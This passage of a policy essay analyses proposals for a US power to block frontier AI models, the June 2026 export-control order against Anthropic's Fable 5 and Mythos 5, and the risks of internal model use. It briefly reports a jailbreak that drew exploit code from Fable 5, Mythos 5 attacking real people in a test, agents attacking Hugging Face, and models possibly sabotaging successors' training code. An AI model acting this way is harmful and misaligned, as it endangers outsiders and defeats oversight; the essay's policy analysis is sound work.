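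If Congress chose court enforcement, the agency could impose remedies only by suing. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic would allow a fast-tracked case, or a provisional order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. Under Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the Department of Homeland Security could directly order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

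Whether a model stays on sale during a court case depends largely on which side has to sue. It normally stays on sale if the government must sue to block it, and stays off if the company must challenge an order. Senate negotiators have considered both approaches. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) summarises a July Punchbowl News report on a draft under which the government would go to court to block models that broke the rules. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by September the negotiators were aiming to let the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge its decisions in federal court. They had not settled how far the government's power would reach.

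According to the Punchbowl report, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions and pushed for public risk disclosures instead. The company said it wanted to strengthen the bill against catastrophic risk. Its objection is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which offers lawsuits by the agency as a safeguard against overreach. Anthropic may have disliked other features of the draft, but it also may not support every option it listed in June.

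Anthropic also proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that developers be able to challenge a remedy through fast judicial review. The equal-standards rule is aimed at cases like the Fable 5 order of June. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans at the time for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

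Under the tightest limit, officials could act only on the listed violations. They could block a model as dangerous only if its developer or an evaluator had found a significant risk, not on their own judgment. The essay appears to give officials more freedom. Amodei wants the decision made "in light of third-party assessment", which would let the government weigh an assessment and disagree with it.

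Even an agency that formed no view of its own about a model would have some discretion, because someone must decide whether the evaluator was qualified and had enough time. An official who wanted to stop a release for political reasons could reject the evaluator. Licensing evaluators in advance would make this harder than judging each one after its verdict is known, although Anthropic would accept either.

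Brendan McCord, who founded a think tank on AI and philosophy, doubts that government can control AI development without arbitrary power. Writing about proposals to slow AI research, he argued that any such regime would rely on "discretion, speed, internal access, and secret evidence", according to MINT Research. The former congressman Brad Carson replied that the FDA's emergency powers would also fail McCord's test. This is a fair defence of emergency powers in general, but a judge would still need to examine the secret evidence soon after they are used, as Anthropic's provisional orders would require.

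### Prior approval or veto

Under prior approval, a company needs a regulator's permission before it may sell a product, whereas under a veto it may sell the product unless the regulator forbids it. Some systems combine the two by adding a waiting period. For example, a company seeking the FDA's permission for a first trial of a new drug in people may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to hold off.

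| | If the regulator does nothing | Burden of proof | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The model stays off the market | The developer must show that it is safe enough | The developer and its customers |
| Waiting period with a veto | The developer may release it after the deadline | The government must object, with reasons, in time | The developer before the deadline, the public after it |
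| Veto | The developer may release it at once | The government must show that it is too dangerous | The public, which is exposed in the meantime |

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the law allows a model at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and an evaluator puts the chance somewhere between 0.2% and 3%. Prior approval would block the model because the developer can't show that the risk is below 1%, while a veto system would allow it because the government can't show that the risk is above 1%. Most estimates of catastrophic risk will be at least this uncertain, so the choice between the two systems may matter more than the quality of the tests.

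Amodei's list of proposals asks only for mandatory tests and a government power to block models, which amounts to a veto. It does not ask the government to certify each model, though readers could easily infer this from his call for "pre-release testing" and his choice of the FAA, which uses prior approval, as the example for the new regulator.

The June framework is further from aircraft certification because nothing in it clearly requires government approval. Neither the evaluator's review nor the system card has to come before the release, so the agency would often first see the evidence on the day the model was released. In those cases, any veto would come after the release.

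OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Amodei's essay. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model but doesn't guarantee that the official test comes before release. Congress could combine the two plans by requiring an evaluation before release and giving the agency a fixed period in which to object.

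Khan points out that OpenAI's requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had enough staff to keep up with reviews. Suppose the agency has two teams, each review takes 30 days, and five developers submit models on the same day. Under prior approval, the last developer waits 90 days, even if its model is safe. With a 30-day deadline, three of the five models go on sale without a completed review, and the public loses that protection. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for a well-funded agency only under prior approval, where a staff shortage delays their releases.

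The Senate negotiators considered another way to divide the burden of proof. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to produce the evidence but would not have to wait for approval. The June framework does much the same through its risk reports. This division is sensible because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but it leaves open whether the developer or the government prevails when the evidence is inconclusive.

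### One model from training to release

Suppose Congress has passed a law based on the June framework, and a developer published its last risk report on 1 February 2028. The developer finishes training a more capable model on 3 April and tests it for the four risks until the end of the month. It also chooses to arrange an independent review before release, and gives the evaluator access from 17 April to 12 May. It plans to publish the system card and release the model on 15 May.

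If the evaluator is satisfied, the developer releases the model on 15 May without needing an official's approval. The agency reads the system card the same day and finds no violation. The next risk report is due on 1 August, and the evaluator's published review of it follows some weeks later. Under prior approval with a 30-day review, the developer would have had to wait until 14 June, and everyone would have lost a month's use of a safe model.

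Suppose that on 10 May the evaluator gets past the safeguards and concludes that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. A careful developer delays the release, repairs its filters, has the evaluator test them again and releases the model on 19 June. The agency has not intervened, but the prospect of a public finding and a penalty may have helped persuade the company to take these steps.

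A reckless developer releases the model on 15 May anyway. The agency could have difficulty stopping it beforehand, because the ground for action refers to models "as deployed" and the June framework doesn't require the evaluator to warn the agency. Congress should add that duty and make clear that a finding about a model awaiting release is enough. Without those changes, suppose the evaluator publishes its finding on 16 May and the agency is ready to act a week later. If a fast-tracked lawsuit takes eight weeks, the time the model spends on sale depends on which powers Congress chose:

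| The agency's power | What happens | Days on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The model never goes on sale | 0 |
| Direct order | The agency withdraws it on 23 May | 8 |
| Provisional order for 30 days, then a court | Withdrawn on 23 May, back on 22 June, withdrawn again on 18 July | 34 |
| Lawsuit only | A court orders its withdrawal on 18 July | 64 |

The provisional order works poorly here because it expires before the court rules. Anthropic says only that such an order would last for a "set period". Congress could prevent the gap by requiring courts to rule before an order expires, or by letting a judge extend it. All these dates also matter only if the developer controls access to the model. If it had published the weights on 15 May, even an order the next day would have come too late.

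In the remaining case, the evaluator is satisfied but the agency is not. The developer releases the model on 15 May with every document in order. On 29 May, scientists at a national laboratory find that the model supplies a step in making a weapon. The government knows from classified work that this step is a major obstacle. The evaluator was qualified and independent, and it had four weeks for its work, but it didn't know that the step mattered.

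If Congress has adopted the rule against acting on the agency's own view, the agency can't act on its evidence alone. It can show the evidence to the developer and the evaluator and hope that one of them changes its conclusion, but the people who would need to see it may lack security clearances. The next scheduled risk report is nine weeks away. The agency might claim that the evaluator must have been unqualified because it missed the danger, but that claim would still rest on the agency's own view of the risk, and a court should reject it. A provisional order wouldn't help, because it also requires one of the listed grounds.

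Letting the government act only on the evaluator's finding would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish a company, which is close to what Anthropic feared in 2024. But it also gives up a second chance to catch dangerous models that the evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator and the government's scientists each notice 80% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger action, the system catches 96% (1 − 0.2²). If only the evaluator's finding counts, it catches 80%. Letting either trigger action would also cause more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, at least one would object to 19% of them.

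Anthropic may have left a way around the problem, because it writes that a government agency would ideally be able to do the independent evaluator's job. If the law counted the national laboratory as an evaluator, the laboratory's finding would give the agency grounds to act on 29 May. The restriction would then protect developers only if the testers and the officials who seek penalties worked for separate bodies.

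When private evaluators do the testing, Congress could let the agency order a second evaluation by a randomly assigned evaluator with the necessary clearances. Congress could also let the agency act on its own view for 30 days, after which the agency would have to persuade a court. Either change would limit the damage from a mistaken or vindictive official to a few weeks' delay.

### A reason to understate the danger

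Under Anthropic's list, a developer's own risk assessment can trigger action against it. A company that writes "significant risk" in its pre-release report gives the agency grounds to act, but it could avoid this by describing the same results as "low but uncertain" risk. A ban on misleading statements offers limited protection against such understatement, because it is hard to prove that a judgement about an uncertain risk was dishonest.

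A company can have a large financial incentive to understate a model's risk. Suppose releasing the model promptly is worth $2 billion in profit, the fine for a misleading report is $1.2 billion, and there is a one-in-four chance that anyone can prove the report misleading. The expected fine is $300 million, so understating the risk is profitable. Even if the company were certain to lose in court, it would gain $800 million, unless the agency could also bar its next model. The company might not even need to lie, because it could run fewer tests and truthfully report that it had found no strong evidence of danger.

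The incentive to understate risk applies only to models that the company intends to release or has already released. A company that finds a significant risk and holds the model back has committed no violation. Congress could also reduce the penalty for a developer that discovers a danger after release, reports it at once and restricts the model. Whistleblowers and evaluators with access to raw test results would make understatement riskier. But evaluators would need the right to see tests that the developer left out of its report, and the June framework doesn't clearly give them that right.

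### How much risk is "significant"?

The June framework refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and the essay to "unacceptable risks". Neither gives a number. The two terms may not mean the same thing, because "significant" describes the size of a risk, while people usually decide whether a risk is "unacceptable" by weighing it against the benefits. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe might be significant and still acceptable to someone who expected the model to help cure several diseases.

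Other proposals have the same weakness. Khan notes that OpenAI's rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on "severe risk", a term it never defines. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* objects that the White House's review covers new models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" without clearly defining either term. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". A statute that used only the word "significant" would give such decisions a legal basis without making them much more predictable.

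A single probability limit would not be enough, because catastrophes differ in size. Suppose one model has a 2% chance per year of enabling a cyberattack that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.1% chance per year of enabling a pandemic that kills a million. A limit of 1% per year would block the first and allow the second, even though the expected deaths per year are 1.2 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The limit should therefore become stricter as the possible harm grows, like the FAA's limits on aircraft failures.

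A per-model limit can also let the total risk grow. If eight developers each release three models a year, and every model has a 0.9% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, all 24 would pass a 1% limit. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 20% (1 − 0.991²⁴). With a limit of 0.1% and models just below it, the chance would be about 2%. An evaluator who examines one developer at a time has no reason to add up these risks, so the agency would have to track the total.

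Evaluators also make mistakes, and how many they make depends on how much evidence of danger they require. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are too dangerous to release. A lenient evaluator, who objects only when the evidence is strong, catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly objects to 2% of the safe ones. A moderate evaluator catches 80% and wrongly objects to 10%, and a strict one catches 96% and wrongly objects to 30%.

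| Evaluator | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Moderate | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Strict | 48 | 2 | 285 | 14% |

Most of the models that the moderate evaluator blocks are safe, even though it judges 90% of safe models correctly, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. Developers could truthfully complain that the agency was usually wrong when it blocked a release. But whether the evaluator is too strict depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

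In this example, the lenient evaluator does the least damage overall if releasing a dangerous model is less than 7.6 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The moderate evaluator does the least damage if the ratio is between 7.6 and about 24, and the strict one does the least if it is higher. Blocking a safe model usually delays it by some weeks while the developer gathers better evidence, so the ratio is probably well above 24 for biological weapons. It might be much lower for a cyberattack that a victim could recover from within days.

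Evaluators can estimate how often they are wrong, but how many safe models to delay for each dangerous one stopped is a public decision. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Under the June framework, each developer would write its own safety framework, and in practice each evaluator would decide what counted as significant.

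The agency could set standards through public rule-making, which could meet the groups' demand without giving officials unchecked discretion over individual models. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, it could set limits based on the size of the harm and specify how strong the evidence must be. Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measurement, so a numerical limit would only look precise. The agency could instead specify test results, such as a model attacking outside systems without authorisation, that would rule out release until the developer shows that it has fixed the cause.

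## How Washington has reviewed and stopped models without such a law

Amodei's fourth premise is that lawmakers can prevent abuse of a narrow power to block models. The federal government does not yet have such a power, but in June 2026 it used a law written for exports to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and then persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. These actions are some of the best evidence of how officials would use a power designed for blocking models.

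### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight days before Amodei published his essay. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. It doesn't cover the other three risks on Amodei's list.

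The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The government's access comes before the release to these partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The order has the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency design the review together, with no single agency in charge, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House advisers.

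Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but that clause applies only to that section. Another clause preserves every power that departments already have under other laws, and a third bars companies from enforcing the order in court. The order therefore gave developers no protection against a department using an older power, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

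### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model, and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red teaming before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

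At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

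The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Officials may also have been concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

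Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Lutnick gave no evidence against its account in his letter. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The comparison with other models is a good argument against restricting only one company, but a weaker argument that the behaviour was harmless, since a dangerous ability that every model had would be a reason to restrict them all. To argue that the behaviour was harmless, Anthropic relies on its judgement that the work was routine cyber defence, which its safeguards blocked only as an extra precaution.

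On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 stayed off the market, although it had stronger safeguards. That makes sense if officials mainly feared unknown users, because they had a list of the organisations receiving Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

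Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That aim is much broader than repairing a safeguard and could cover almost anything an administration wanted from a developer.

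### An export law used as a recall

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

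The letter cites two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm raises doubts about three parts of the argument:

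- **The model.** The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter doesn't identify that item, and the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- **Remote access.** Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and never receive the weights. In three opinions since 2009, the department had advised that using software this way is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.
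- **The users.** The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department skipped the consultation and public notice that the rules on emerging technology require, whether it tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts often decline to rule on an order the government has already withdrawn, so another developer could receive a similar order while these questions remain open.

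Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. The letter worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' citizenship. Otherwise, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, including any American criminal who knew Amazon's technique. A developer that can check citizenship could comply with the next letter and keep selling the same model to Americans, so the government would need another power to stop a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

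### Would the June framework have allowed it?

In its 12 June statement, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said Lutnick's order did not meet that standard. The company's own framework, published two days earlier, would almost certainly not have allowed the order.

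The agency would have needed a finding of significant catastrophic risk from Anthropic or an independent evaluator, since missing documents and inadequate evaluators were not at issue. Anthropic had found no such risk, and Amazon could not have served as the evaluator because it is a large investor in Anthropic. An official determined to act might have argued that the earlier testers must have had too little time, since they had missed Amazon's technique. A court would probably have rejected that argument, given the thousands of hours of testing.

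Even with a valid finding, the agency would have needed an "extreme" case to restrict a model already on sale. This case would not have qualified if, as Anthropic says, Amazon had unlocked a capability that much weaker models already had.

The framework would have protected Anthropic less well against a sudden order. Anthropic's proposal doesn't require the agency to warn a developer or give written reasons before acting. The agency would have to set out its case in court if it had to sue, but if Congress allowed provisional orders, Anthropic could have received much the same letter on the same Friday evening.

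The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a stricter timetable. Named senior officials could halt a release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Without such a request, an order issued at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June would have expired at the same time on Monday 15 June. To keep the order in force, the government would ultimately have had to show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

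| | Order of 12 June | June framework | ARI's emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A listed violation, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who judges the danger | Commerce Department | Developer or independent evaluator, under the strictest version | Senior officials with technical advisers, then a court |
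| Reasons given to the developer | Legal grounds but no specific concern | No rule, though a lawsuit would disclose them | Evidence presented in court |
| Court review | Only if someone sues | Before or soon after the order, depending on the option chosen | Government must seek it within 72 hours |

The Commerce Department's method had the advantage of speed. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that gave any user Mythos 5's full hacking ability, the department could have had Fable 5 taken offline the same evening. Under the framework, the agency might have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm the finding. Congress could let a credible outside report trigger a short emergency order while government testers try to reproduce the result.

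Officials would also need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much ability a technique unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. The agency could adopt such a scale but should set its own threshold for a recall, because the companies drafting the scale would be judged by it.

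### Releases held back on request

The government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied on 26 June, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

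CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration gave the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official rejected the term "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when to release. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had shut down the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, which had reportedly refused an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company in OpenAI's position had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order.

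An informal hold also leaves a developer with nothing to challenge in court. Anthropic could have challenged Lutnick's letter, but OpenAI had only agreed to a request. The public had no official finding to examine, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day hold prevented any harm or merely delayed a safe product.

ARI's claim that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria is somewhat stronger than the named cases support. Those cases are the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model to review before release, but there is no sign that the review held the model back. Other requests may have stayed private. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies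 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 4 August, the White House presented its review framework to the leading developers but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Companies that build open models fear that this will lead customers to prefer closed ones that appear to have government approval.

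The government has a sound reason to keep some of the review secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn what the government considers hard to defend. But the government could publish who decides, how long they have, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal without revealing any of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned that a lack of accountability would damage public trust.

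Late in September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Giving American defenders a head start is a reasonable aim, but getting models later would give Britain's AISI less chance to find safety problems before the public does. AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release, and in July it discovered that Mythos 5 would attack real people during a hacking test.

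The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary too, so the government cannot enforce it if a developer breaks its promise. The companies' promises also do not stop officials from using export controls again.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when Lutnick sent his letter. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that senior officials and advisers had also publicly attacked the company. David Sacks, Trump's former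 AI adviser, had called it "woke" and "leftist".

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

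The two designations rest on different laws, so the rulings can't simply be read as answers to the same question. The California ruling is the strongest evidence that officials will use a security power to punish a developer for its views. The appeals ruling shows the risk of relying on judges to prevent this. Any developer can influence its own models, so a court that accepts that ability as a security risk could accept the same argument against almost any AI company. Judges would have a clearer standard to apply if a statute required evidence of a specific danger than if it used a term as broad as "national security".

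The evidence is mixed on whether the June order was also meant to punish Anthropic. The administration restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, for a stated reason that applied to both companies. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic while still fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's designation. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily might explain the difference without any political motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Outsiders could have judged this better if Lutnick had given his reasons and applied a published standard.

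### A new law or another weapon?

The case for a statute is that the government already blocks models, and that if Congress does nothing, officials will keep doing so through private letters and requests, without agreed criteria or a deadline. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

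Opponents can use the same events to argue that officials will misuse whatever power they get. The administration promised in an executive order not to create mandatory licensing, but forced two models off the market ten days later. The Center for American Progress itself imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute fears a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration attempted. A new statute might give such a regime a firmer legal basis and make it harder to challenge.

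The June framework's rule of equal treatment would have forced the Commerce Department to explain why Fable 5 had to be stopped when other models that could do the same work were not. The framework would also give the agency no general power to choose who gets a model early, which is the power most open to political favours. These limits depend on officials obeying them and courts enforcing them promptly, but no comparable limits were in force in June, so the events of that month are not an example of such limits failing.

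The framework's more serious weakness is that it restrains only the new agency. If the agency could not act because no evaluator had found a significant risk, the Commerce Secretary could still send another is-informed letter. Officials would then choose between the statute and export law as it suited them, and developers would face two powers to block their models. The Center for American Progress anticipates this by asking for disclosure and court review whichever legal authority the government uses.

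Congress would therefore have to limit the existing powers in the same law that creates the new one. It could leave export controls in place for sending model weights abroad and for access by hostile governments, which is close to what they were designed for. But an order that in practice removed a model from the American market would have to meet the new law's tests, even if it mentioned only foreigners. Even the best-drafted blocking power would not have protected Anthropic on 12 June without such a clause.

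## Whether testing at release comes too late

Amodei's fifth premise, that release is the right moment to check a model, holds fairly well for dangers that come from the model's users. Someone who wants help with a pathogen or a break-in usually can't get it until the developer gives outsiders access, so a test shortly before then is early enough. A test at release is too late for harm that begins inside the company, and by November 2026 Amodei himself was asking for checks from the day training starts.

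### What can go wrong before release

A developer has to run a model to learn what it can do, often in many copies with tools and network access. The model can therefore harm outsiders before release, whereas an aircraft that never leaves the ground endangers few people apart from those working on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved, so a check at release would not have examined it.

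A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens is a better comparison. American law requires laboratories to register before they can hold certain pathogens, even if they never sell anything, because an accident or theft can happen as soon as the pathogens are in the building.

Thieves can steal a model's weights long before its release, since developers save copies throughout training. A stolen copy lacks the filters, account checks and monitoring that might persuade an evaluator to pass the released version. A foreign intelligence service that has broken into a developer's network can steal a risky model even if the developer decides not to release it.

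A model can also do harm while working for its own developer, which may give it more access than any customer would. METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report dealt with this danger. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that METR agreed the risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the private version of the report, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

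That kind of reassurance doesn't carry over to a more capable model, because the main reason for calling the risk low no longer applies. The company may also start using the new model internally weeks or months before anyone outside can.

The remaining danger is that an unreleased model helps build its successor. Anthropic reported in September that AI "led" 26% of its research and development and did none of it fully autonomously, according to the same article. If a model leaves a flaw in its successor's training code, testing the first model at release won't remove the flaw. The delay before testing matters more when new models come more often. A company that finishes a model every four months and keeps each one internal for six months before release would already be using the next model when evaluators reported on the last.

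Testing at release therefore comes early enough to address most biological and cyber misuse, except for theft and the occasional malicious employee. For loss of control and automated research, much of the danger comes before release.

### What the June framework says about internal use

Anthropic took these dangers into account in June. Its framework's security and theft-reporting duties apply whether or not a developer has released the model. Developers' risk reports must cover substantially riskier internal models, and the evaluators' access to a developer's "most capable models" could include unreleased ones.

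The power to act on the findings is much less clear. The ground for acting on a dangerous model refers to models "as deployed", and the agency's remedies all concern deployment. Anthropic never defines "deployed". It writes of models that a developer "deploys internally", which suggests that internal use counts. But its definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" and "deployment" separately. It also recommends following California's SB 53 for that definition, and under SB 53, giving a model to one's own staff is not deployment.

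A developer's lawyers would argue that "deployment" excludes internal use. Congress could settle the question by defining the term to include it, but the agency would still have no power over training, because a model in training hasn't been deployed.

The reporting rules also leave a gap. If the company in the earlier example kept its model, which finished training on 3 April 2028, for its own research, no system card would be due, because only a general release triggers one. The public would first hear of the model in the risk report of 1 August, 120 days later, and only if it counted as "substantially riskier". The developer would be the first to judge that.

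Outsiders can examine internal models before release. METR reviewed agents inside four developers early in 2026, with access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. A law could require the same access whenever a developer starts using a substantially stronger model internally.

### How Amodei's position moved

When the essay appeared, Anthropic had already said in an early June blog post that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing", the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. In the post, the company warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. But the June framework included no mechanism for slowing development.

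Some researchers thought the warning was overdone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who complained of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no cause for concern. Giansiracusa saw the growing share of code written by AI as evidence that the technology was helpful. He was right that lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't rely on them.

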